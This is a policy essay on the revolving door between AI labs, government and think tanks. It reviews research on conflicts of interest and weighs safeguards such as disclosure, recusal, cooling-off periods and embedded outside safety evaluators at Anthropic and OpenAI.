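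In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) matched about a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and the firms that later hired some of those examiners. In a 2024 revision, they report that examiners' approval rates were 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points higher for firms that later hired them than for other firms. At those rates, an examiner who approved 67 of every 100 applications from other firms would approve about 76 to 79 of every 100 from her future employer.

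Better applications are an unlikely explanation. The office assigns applications almost at random within each technical team, so examiners can't pick the easy ones from a favourite firm. In their strictest test, the economists also compared each examiner's decisions with her decisions on other firms' applications, and adjusted for firms whose applications do well with all examiners.

Three further results suggest that examiners favoured firms because they hoped to work there, rather than favouring firms they liked and only later thinking of working there. First, examiners were also more generous, by about 5 points, to other firms in the same postcode as the one that hired them, where they might equally have hoped to work. Second, the favour to future employers averaged about 7 points in years when private hiring was weak and 16 points when it was strong. Third, examiners who later left were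 more generous to firms near their old colleges, which they had chosen before they saw any patent files, while examiners who stayed were not.

Patents that examiners granted to their future employers also received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, which suggests that the examiners were approving weaker inventions. Tabakovic and Wollmann don't think that firms had to promise anyone a job, since an examiner who is about to ask a firm for work may avoid annoying it.

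Credit analysts at rating agencies, who judge how likely companies are to repay their debts, have a similar conflict of interest because some move to companies they have rated. *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared departing analysts' ratings with those of other agencies and found that the analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before switching jobs, but not the ratings of other companies they covered. Tabakovic and Wollmann put the inflation at roughly a tenth of a standard deviation, which is modest.

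### Lawyers at the securities regulator

The best-known evidence for the effort theory comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) traces the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of them left for private law firms. The leniency theory predicts that these lawyers were softer than their colleagues while at the SEC, and the effort theory that they were tougher.

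The researchers measured how much money the SEC collected, whether its lawyer referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether she charged the chief executive personally. Lawyers who later joined law firms won larger damages in cases that had any, but did no better or worse on the other two measures. The differences were clearer among lawyers who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC. Compared with lawyers who joined a firm at the median for this defense work, those who joined one at the 75th percentile had won 28% higher damages, and their cases were 6.8% more likely to lead to criminal proceedings and 7.4% more likely to include charges against the chief executive.

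There were exceptions among lawyers who later joined these specialist firms. Enforcement was weaker on some measures for those based in Washington, where they had more access to senior SEC officials. It was also weaker for those who joined firms with many former SEC staff. Such firms may hire more for contacts than for courtroom skill, so one would expect leniency to help a lawyer get hired there.

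DeHaan and colleagues acknowledge a large limitation of their study, which covers only cases that the SEC chose to bring. Court records wouldn't show that a lawyer had quietly let an investigation drop, and a future employer might value that favour more than a smaller fine. The researchers also couldn't study how the prospect of a job affects the way officials write rules. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, still called the research on departing SEC staff inconclusive.

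### How both theories can be true

The patent and SEC results can both be true because the researchers made different comparisons. deHaan and colleagues mostly asked whether SEC lawyers who left had been tougher than those who stayed. Tabakovic and Wollmann asked whether patent examiners treated their future employers better than they treated everyone else. An official can do her job better than her colleagues and still favour a particular firm.

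Kempf (2019), in *The Job Rating Game*, studied 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's, using 24,406 ratings of complex securities issued between 2000 and 2009. She measured an analyst's accuracy by how much a separate team at Moody's later had to correct the ratings. Banks that sold such securities were 78% more likely to hire an analyst who was one standard deviation more accurate than average, a difference of 5.5 percentage points. Analysts also seem to have responded to the prospect of a bank job, since their accuracy improved by 38% to 44% when their chances of getting one rose by one standard deviation.

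General optimism didn't help an analyst's career, but an analyst who was generous about a particular bank's securities was more likely to be hired by that bank.

Patent examiners who later left for law firms granted patents that received 6% to 9% more citations than their colleagues' did, except for the ones they granted to their future employers and nearby firms. Similarly, a think-tank scholar who joins a lab could have written better reports than her peers and still have been too gentle about that lab. Her general reputation wouldn't reveal this, so a reader would have to compare what she wrote about the lab with what she wrote about its rivals.

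### What companies gain from hiring officials

Companies might want a former official for her knowledge or her contacts. The two are usually hard to separate because she gains both in the same career. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) separates them by looking at what happens when a senator leaves office, since a lobbyist who once worked for that senator loses a contact but keeps her knowledge.

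Blanes i Vidal and colleagues found that when a US senator left office, the revenue of lobbyists who had worked for that senator fell by 24% on average, or about $182,000 a year for a typical lobbyist. The fall came within six months and lasted. It was large for lobbyists connected to senators on the powerful Finance and Appropriations committees. For former staff of House members, the average effect was small and not statistically significant. The estimate for senators rests on only 88 lobbyists, though the researchers found no sign that their revenue had been falling beforehand.

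Clients were evidently paying for access, but the lobbyists kept about three-quarters of their revenue. Some of that may have come from other contacts and some from knowing how Congress works, but the study doesn't show how much came from each.

Banks seem to hire former regulators more for expertise. *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) studied financial firms that appointed former regulators as executives or directors between 2001 and 2015. The firms' share prices rose by an average of 0.6% relative to the industry when the appointments were announced. Investors might have expected special treatment or better management. In the following quarter, firm-specific swings in share price fell by about 7.5%, and firms with former regulators were more likely to have a chief risk officer. The changes were mostly stronger when the recruit came from an agency that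 monitors banks' risk-taking.

Shive and Forster found scant evidence that the firms paid lower fines in the two years before or after the appointment. Because they could see only public penalties, they concluded only that any trading of favours was "not flagrant". If AI labs resemble banks in this respect, a lab that appoints a safety expert may become safer, as Paul Christiano hopes OpenAI will. But the banks may already have decided to take fewer risks and hired a regulator to help, in which case the appointment did not cause the change.

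*Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* (Emery and Faccio, 2025) tracked 420,153 people in top posts at 12,869 firms between 2000 and 2018. More than half the firms had at least one person who had worked for a federal agency. After a firm appointed someone who had left an agency within the past two years, its yearly chance of winning a government contract was 74% to 87% higher than it had been three or more years before the appointment. Firms that appointed people who had been out of government longer saw no such rise, so the benefit apparently depends on fresh knowledge or contacts.

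Emery and Faccio think firms benefit from appointing former officials mainly because of the officials' knowledge, but the government also paid more. Firms were more than twice as likely to renegotiate contracts after appointing a former official, and when they did, the price increases were 24% larger. Their chance of winning a contract was already higher in the year before the appointment. The appointment could have been a reward for a favour, or the firm could have hired the official to help carry out the contract.

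This is the closest match for recruits such as Katrina Mulligan and Joel Meyer, who handle their labs' business with the government. Whether their employers win contracts will be public record, unlike the recruits' influence on opinion.

Companies also employ many more policy specialists than lobbyists. *Investing in Political Expertise* (Hall and Sun, 2026) used job listings to identify more than 250,000 Americans in policy roles, and estimated, "very roughly", that corporate policy teams are 13 times as large as lobbying teams. Anthropic looks typical, with a policy team of 70 and seven in-house lobbyists, so lobbying disclosures would miss most of its team.

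### What carries over to AI

These effects vary too much in size for an estimate from one field to apply to AI. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) describes this variation across American agencies, contrasting evidence of capture at the patent office with more favourable findings elsewhere. Some differences between AI policy and these fields suggest less bias among AI experts, and others suggest more.

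Most of the people in these studies had formal power over individual cases. An examiner's approval, for example, is worth money to a particular firm. AI commentators don't have this kind of power. Dean Ball could praise or criticise OpenAI's policies before he joined, but his approval had no formal effect, and a lab has less reason to reward a favourable article than a favourable ruling.

Stock analysts are a better comparison, because they too can only influence opinion. They work at brokerages and publish forecasts that investors are free to ignore. Ben Lourie of UCLA found that analysts who went on to work for companies they covered had favoured those companies beforehand, Business Insider reported. In another study of research analysts, reposted by Hedge Fund Alpha, those whose forecasts were biased towards potential employers went on to have better careers, while bias towards other companies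 brought no such benefit. So people can slant their judgements towards a future employer even without formal power. The researchers left open whether investors notice the slant. For AI commentators, the equivalent question would be whether audiences see them as independent.

Officials who test AI models or award contracts are more like the patent examiners, while officials who draft AI rules resemble a group that the SEC study couldn't cover. Emery and Faccio describe research from 2022 in which Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao found that agency staff who later moved to the private sector had issued fewer regulations than colleagues who stayed, and that their regulations cost less to comply with. This fits the leniency theory, but newer work by Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang complicates it by finding that regulators who go through the revolving door are more active than others. The two results may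 be compatible, because an active regulator isn't necessarily strict.

The AI job market probably makes leniency more tempting than the patent job market does. Patent examiners could choose among dozens of law firms in many cities, but still favoured firms near the one that hired them. An AI policy expert who wants to work at a frontier lab has only a few options, two of them in San Francisco, so offending one lab rules out a large share of the possible employers. The examiners' favouritism was also about twice as large in years of strong hiring, and the labs have been hiring policy staff quickly.

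The effort theory depends on someone checking the work. Banks could see which Moody's analysts were accurate because the agency corrected its ratings. Nobody keeps a comparable record of which AI policy papers turned out to be right, and many of their claims, such as what a law will do to innovation, take years to test. Labs may instead hire people who are well known or well liked, in which case the prospect of a job gives experts less reason to be accurate.

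It is also unclear what leniency towards AI labs would look like in a policy expert. A patent examiner who wants to please a firm can grant its patent. An expert who wants to please the labs might oppose a safety law because it would cost the labs money, or support it because it would cost their smaller rivals more. Researchers would have to decide which position favours a lab before counting how many experts took it.

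Small samples are another obstacle. To detect a slant of a tenth of a standard deviation, the size Cornaggia and colleagues found, a researcher comparing two sets of independent articles would need about 1,600 in each set. That assumes the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% chance of catching a real effect. The think-tank scholars who have joined frontier labs have probably written fewer than 1,600 articles about their future employers in total. A large slant, like the patent examiners', would take fewer articles to detect.

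Most of the evidence for leniency is about what people did before they changed jobs, so some of the doubt about a scholar who joins a lab should apply to her last two or three years before the move, especially if she wrote about that lab. The opposite move, from industry into government, looks less worrying, though there is only one comparison here. deHaan and colleagues examined a smaller set of SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms and found no systematic difference in how their cases ended.

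Officials can also come to share an industry's outlook without wanting a job in it. ProMarket, a publication on competition and regulation, describes how SEC lawyers deal constantly with defence lawyers, who are hostile to class actions by investors, and rarely meet the lawyers who bring such cases. An official who tests AI models may similarly spend much more time with lab staff than with people who have complaints about the labs. Studies that compare people who left an agency with people who stayed would not detect this influence if it affected both groups.

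### How companies influence AI policy

Most research on influence in AI policy describes channels of influence without measuring their effects. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts about regulatory capture in American AI policy. Fifteen named agenda-setting, or steering which problems policymakers discuss and neglect. Thirteen named advocacy, such as lobbying, ten named academic capture, or influence over universities and their research, and nine named information management. Seven named influence over the media, and seven named "cultural capture through status", in which officials defer to people they admire.

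Hiring could strengthen most of these six channels, though it isn't one of them. A respected scholar who joins a lab brings her status with her, and officials who have listened to her for years may continue to do so.

These counts measure how many people mentioned a channel, not how often companies use it or whether it works. Experts may have mentioned agenda-setting most because it is the easiest kind of influence to suspect and the hardest to disprove. The interviewees mainly feared that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that overemphasised some goals.

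Others worry that the labs will get rules they like. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that laws written for a new technology tend to protect the largest companies. These companies gain a lot from shaping the details, while everyone else loses too little to fight back, and regulators who lack expertise depend on the industry for it. He therefore favors relying on general law and passing few new statutes. Ball made a related case in 2025, before he joined OpenAI, but thought the danger from technology companies was smaller than many assume, because they had rarely lobbied for rules that would shut out competitors. He also expected pressure from professions that AI threatens, such as teaching, medicine and law.

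The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* lists the revolving door alongside lobbying, political donations and retaliation against whistleblowers. It reports that the industry had in some cases benefited when former policymakers went to advise or work for large AI companies, and that the most common message was that regulation stifles innovation. This kind of mapping shows that a practice exists, but the existence of the revolving door was hardly in dispute.

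When American agencies plan a rule or want advice, they usually have to accept written comments from the public. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) used these comments to test directly for information capture, in which companies swamp regulators with technical material that nobody else can match. The study collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal requests about AI and extracted the sources that each one cited.

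Tran and colleagues found little sign of information capture in comments to regulators. Among comments of the same length, those from businesses contained less evidence than others, and those from universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. The study concludes only that comments alone are not a means of information capture. Companies can also make their case in private meetings, and a regulator may give more weight to a lab's unsupported statement about its own models than to a professor's well-cited comment. The study counted citations but did not trace whether any of them changed a rule.

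Tran and colleagues distinguish "issue advocates", who bring evidence for the policy they favour, from "honest brokers", who bring evidence that widens the range of options. An expert can play either role at a university or at a lab. The comments usually include names and affiliations, so someone could check which academic commenters later took jobs at AI companies and whether, before leaving, they cited different evidence from colleagues who stayed.

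## Which safeguards protect independence, and whom do they convince?

The simplest safeguard is to disclose an expert's affiliation at the top of a public comment. Stronger ones limit what she may decide, own or sign. A safeguard can keep a job from changing what she believes, let her say what she believes, or give her audience reason to be less suspicious. Most do only one of these.

### Disclosure

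Disclosure tells listeners about a conflict of interest so that they can correct for it. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested whether this works in an experiment for their 2005 paper, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Students guessed the value of the coins in several jars, which they saw only briefly and from a distance. Other students, who had examined the jars closely, advised them. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was high. Some guessers learned how their adviser was paid.

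Advisers with no conflict of interest suggested about $16 a jar on average. Those who profited from high guesses suggested about $20 when the guessers didn't know this, and about $24 when they did. Guessers who knew guessed about $6 below the advice instead of $3. That extra $3 was less than the $4 increase in the advice, so disclosure left the advisers earning more and the guessers earning less.

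The same researchers later offered two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect listeners to discount what they say, or because they feel that listeners who have had fair warning can look after themselves.

Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found in 2013 that people trusted an adviser less after he disclosed a conflict of interest, but felt more pressure to follow his advice because refusing it would look like accusing him of bias. The pressure eased when someone else made the disclosure or when people could decide in private. A junior official meeting a lab's head of policy might feel this pressure, while someone reading a lab employee's newsletter at home would feel little of it.

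Other experiments are more encouraging. In 2014 Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest, and more of them turned it down when they knew they would have to disclose it. In 2019 Sah found that disclosure could make advice less biased where advisers had a strong norm of putting the client first, as doctors do. AI policy has no such norm, but many critics read the same documents as the advisers, and an adviser who expects someone to check their claims has less room to exaggerate.

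Disclosure therefore helps mostly by changing what people do before anyone reads it. A think tank that has to publish its donors, for example, may decline a grant that would look bad. Disclosure's effect on readers is less certain, as the conflicting medical experiments suggest, though readers probably react worse to a conflict that someone tried to hide.

### Recusal and giving up outside posts

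Recusal keeps a conflicted person out of particular decisions without changing what she believes. US law already requires much of it. A federal official commits a crime by taking part in a matter that would affect her own finances, those of an organisation she serves as a director, or those of a company with which she is negotiating for a job. Paul Christiano's promise to recuse himself from government work on OpenAI is therefore probably close to what the law would require anyway.

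The effect of recusal depends on how many decisions it covers. Suppose an agency makes 40 decisions a year, of which 4 name a particular lab and another 16 affect the AI industry as a whole. If the agency's chair works for that lab and recuses herself only from the 4, she still decides 16 matters in which her employer has an interest. If she recuses herself from all 20, she misses half of the agency's decisions.

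Outsiders can see an expert resign, but they can't watch her recuse herself. Matt Clifford's critics were unmoved by his offer to stand aside from decisions at ARIA and called his exit the right decision. Resigning takes away an expert's power and access to new information, but not her contacts. The calculation is different for a commentator, whose outside post mostly supplies a title. Dean Ball's place at a think tank gave him somewhere to return to if he fell out with OpenAI, which may have made him freer to speak. But it also let readers see him as a scholar when he was an executive, so a sceptic could reasonably have preferred that he give it up.

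### Cooling-off periods

US law restricts what former officials may do for a new employer much more than whom they may work for. Former executive-branch officials may never try to influence the government on a specific matter, such as a contract, that they personally handled. Senior officials may not lobby their old department for one year after leaving, and the most senior, such as cabinet secretaries, must wait two. Most of these rules allow a former official to advise new colleagues behind the scenes from her first day. A separate law bars some officials who handled contracts worth over $10 million from accepting pay from the contractor for a year after that work.

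The limits on congressional staff are even narrower. A House member's former senior aide may not lobby that member's office for a year but may lobby the other 434, so Justin Maturo could go from a House office to Anthropic's lobbying team within a quarter. President Biden made his appointees sign a pledge with stricter limits, but President Trump revoked the executive order that required it in January 2025.

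Britain abolished its Advisory Committee on Business Appointments in October 2025 and divided its work. The prime minister's independent adviser on ministerial standards handles former ministers, the Civil Service Commission handles the most senior officials, and departments handle everyone else. The old committee could publish a disapproving letter but couldn't punish anyone. The government now expects ministers who break the rules to repay their severance money. Tom Darling, in his openDemocracy article, still wants a statutory cooling-off period for anyone who moves from making policy to a company the policy covers.

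The best evidence for a waiting period is Emery and Faccio's study of federal contractors, in which firms gained contracts only after appointing people who had left government within the past two years. A two-year wait would presumably remove most of that advantage, and a one-year wait would remove less.

A waiting period does less to stop officials from being lenient toward a lab before they leave office. Suppose an official could earn $300,000 a year more at a lab and would stay for five years. If a one-year wait delays her start but not her departure from the lab, her extra pay falls from $1.5 million to $1.2 million. The job is less tempting, but she still has little reason to criticize the lab harshly.

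Waiting periods also don't cover the think-tank scholars and newsletter writers who cause most of the arguments about independence, because they hold no government office. Ball left the White House in August 2025, so even a one-year ban on joining a lab would have delayed him by only about a month.

### Giving up or donating equity

Refusing equity removes its effects on what an expert believes and says. It's also the most expensive safeguard for the expert, since equity is often the largest part of a lab's offer.

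Donating equity is cheaper but protects independence less. The policy specialist whose shares would lose $100,000 in value under a proposed law would lose only $20,000 herself if she had pledged 80% of them to charity, and the charity would lose the other $80,000. But if she thinks her donations save lives, she may mind the charity's loss more than her own, and could hope just as much that the law fails. Dustin Moskovitz's transfer of his Anthropic stake to his own charity has this weakness.

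Selling shares is a cleaner safeguard. The US government makes many officials choose between selling shares and recusing themselves, and lets those who sell defer the capital gains tax. Anthropic's staff could also sell now that the company has listed, subject to any restrictions on early sales.

Nobody seems to have tested whether these safeguards persuade an audience. Publicity probably matters, since Rishi Sunak's critics didn't mention that he donated his pay, while Jacob Coxon's forfeited shares became part of his story.

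### Written editorial independence

A contract can promise an employee that nobody will approve or edit what she publishes. This only partly protects her freedom to speak, because her manager still decides on her promotion, and it doesn't prevent the job from influencing what she believes. Ball could have made OpenAI's promise to him more convincing by publishing the clause, along with a running list of subjects the company had asked him not to discuss.

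Companies like the other half of this arrangement, that the employee doesn't speak for them. In June, OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) stated that staff who donate to or advise political groups do so as individuals, that the company has given nothing to candidates or super PACs, and that no outside group speaks for it. OpenAI had to explain this because its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given money to Leading the Future, a political group active on AI. The company wrote that it doesn't direct the group and has no visibility into its operations.

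A disclaimer that the president of OpenAI funds politics as a private citizen may be entirely accurate. But it is hard for a legislator to see him that way and then treat him as the company's representative when he answers questions about Chinese models a month later. Such disclaimers are more believable from employees who have less power over the company's policy.

### Embedded evaluators

The safeguards so far apply to people labs hire. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI offered to admit outside evaluators. Dario Amodei said that evaluators working inside Anthropic should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI. If the evaluators are good, outsiders would no longer have to take an employee's word about confidential test results.

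The negotiations were more difficult than the announcements suggested. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. Anthropic said this didn't describe all its talks, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole reports. The companies had a real difficulty, because the details of how a lab trains a model may be both its most valuable secret and the best evidence of whether the model is dangerous.

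Anthropic reached an agreement with METR first. On 15 October, Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR staff received company laptops, desks and access to internal systems. OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that study how AI models behave. The published terms differ considerably.

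| Evaluator and lab | What the evaluator may see | What the lab can do to its report |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what the lab's own risk staff see, except customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Approve or refuse publication |
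| Apollo at OpenAI | Agreed models, data and approved staff, for four months | Redact confidential evidence, and decline to confirm what staff said |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected safety tests, for six weeks | Redact confidential material, and bar results on internal-only models |

OpenAI's terms fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no evaluator could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the access. Mother Jones objected in *OpenAI's "independent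 assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI approves the evaluators' staff and picks which employees Apollo can interview. The magazine disclosed that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought the choice of evaluators was good but noticed that none of the four projects would check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Outsiders need the most help with that question, because lab staff can be sincere about the commitments without knowing whether another team is keeping them.

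In October, OpenAI fired three safety employees who might have been useful informants, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had talked to outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, a current employee now has a reason to hesitate before volunteering anything to Apollo. Apollo also can't publish what she says unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way.

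The terms also have strengths. OpenAI may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly what limited its work, and Transluce will list what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. If EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) is accurate, Apollo was already complaining in early December that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, possibly too far for it to reach a conclusion. Readers can learn something from such a complaint even when they can't from the final report. Transluce will also give an unredacted version to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, so Christiano and his colleagues should see what the public doesn't.

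Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which inspectors work permanently inside the largest banks (UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*). The inspectors are similarly embedded, but they work for the government, and a bank can't ask them to leave. Anthropic can end its agreement with METR, or not renew it, and would face only embarrassment.

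### Who pays the evaluators?

Each way of paying evaluators has a drawback. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI provides the computing power. Nonprofits in talks with Anthropic would use their own funds, while Anthropic pays directly for work by Faculty, part of the consultancy Accenture (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*). Accenture and Anthropic also run a joint business group. A number of evaluators had argued in an open letter that anyone embedded at a lab shouldn't have other significant business with it. Anthropic's own criteria for an evaluator's independence include holding no shares in the developer and taking no funding from it (Punto Informatico, *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*). Faculty doesn't appear to meet the funding criterion.

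Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, so its work resembles consulting. thezvi relayed a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire turned down that much money, which is decent evidence that its staff value their independence, but OpenAI could make another offer. An evaluator that might later sell itself to the lab is in a similar position to the patent examiner who might later work for the law firm.

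Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the labs pay into a common fund, so that no evaluator depends on the company it is examining. This works only if somebody other than the labs decides who gets the money. The proposal would have the Frontier Model Forum, the labs' own industry body, start the fund. An evaluator who offended one lab would be protected, but might still worry about contradicting a view the labs share, for instance on whether governments should license them.

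### Are the outsiders independent?

Critics who discount lab employees usually compare them with outsiders, who also have funders. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations that developers cited in 75 system cards, the documents they publish about new models. The developers had done 68% of the evaluations themselves. A few outside organisations did much of the rest. These organisations got their funding from a small group of foundations, companies and governments, and some received money from the developers they were assessing.

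METR says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it has accepted free model access and computing credits. It needs both to do the work, so refusing them would make it more independent but much less useful. It also has a personal link to the OpenAI Foundation's board because it began in Christiano's research centre.

Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, did worse on disclosure. In late 2024 it released FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems for testing models. OpenAI had paid for it and could see most of the problems and answers. Epoch made this public only around the day that OpenAI announced a record score on the test, and some of the mathematicians who had written problems hadn't known. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, admitted that it should have pushed harder for the right to tell them. He said that the contract had prevented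 earlier disclosure and that OpenAI had promised verbally not to train on the problems. OpenAI may well have kept that promise, and the score may have been sound. But the score was worth quoting because readers trusted Epoch, and for about a month they had done so without knowing that OpenAI had paid for the test.

Think tanks have faced the same suspicion for longer. In 2017 New America, in Washington, parted with Barry Lynn, whose team had praised a large European fine against Google. Google, its chairman Eric Schmidt and his family's foundation had given New America more than $21 million over the years. New America's president, Anne-Marie Slaughter, denied that Google was involved and said that Lynn had failed to work openly with colleagues. Outsiders can't tell whether Google influenced his departure. Even so, a scholar at any think tank with a large technology donor might start avoiding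 a subject because of the case, without anybody asking her to.

In 2025, OpenAI questioned the independence of its critics. During its legal fight with Elon Musk, who owns a rival lab, it subpoenaed several nonprofits, including the campaign groups Encode and the Midas Project, about their funding. OpenAI's Jason Kwon said Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side and the company wanted to know who was behind it. Both groups said Musk didn't fund them, and Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, called the subpoena intimidation. It is fair to ask whether a rival pays your critics, but small charities can't easily afford to answer in court, and OpenAI could have asked them to publish a list of donors. Calvin still comments on OpenAI and was among those who thought the METR agreement was too narrow.

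The outsiders in these cases still have weaker conflicts of interest than lab staff. A foundation whose main donor once invested in Anthropic has a more distant stake in a bill than an employee whose savings are in Anthropic shares. But the worked example's figure for an outsider, 20 false claims out of 100, would be too low for some outsiders. A reader comparing a lab's economist with a think tank's should look up the funders of both.

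### The case against strict rules

The usual objection to strict rules is that few people understand frontier models, and most of them learned by working at a lab. Christiano could design the government's tests partly because he had spent four years at OpenAI. Miles Brundage spent six years there before founding AVERI, a nonprofit that works on how to audit the labs. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that 47 co-authors joined him on AVERI's first proposal. A rule that kept recent lab staff out of oversight would have excluded both men and many others who can tell when a lab is hiding something.

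Rules about later jobs could also make it harder for government to recruit. Officials accept lower pay partly because the experience will be valuable afterwards. If a ban removes that prospect, people without savings are the most likely to turn the post down. The credit analysts Kempf studied became more accurate when their chances of a bank job improved, so a ban might also reduce the effort that ambitious officials put in.

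Competence matters for evaluators as well. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, called the testing of groups of AI agents "a mess". The investigators of the Hugging Face attack, who are among the most experienced, had so much material that they delegated most of the analysis to AI agents, whose output was often wrong. Fully independent people with no lab experience would probably have found less.

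The risk of losing expertise is a strong argument against hiring bans but a weak one against most other safeguards. An expert can join a lab and decline its equity, or join an evaluator and publish her contract, without anyone losing her knowledge. Even a two-year limit on lobbying leaves her free to do safety research on her first day. The hard cases are jobs whose value lies in her contacts, where the limit takes away much of what the company hired her for, though few people would call that a loss of expertise.

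The objectors also tend to consider only the experts whom a rule would keep out, but some experts may stay away because there are no rules. An academic who cares about her reputation might advise a lab or a ministry if she could point to published terms that her colleagues respected, but decline if she had only its assurance. Nobody has counted these people either, and a survey of academics who turned down such offers would be an inexpensive way to start.
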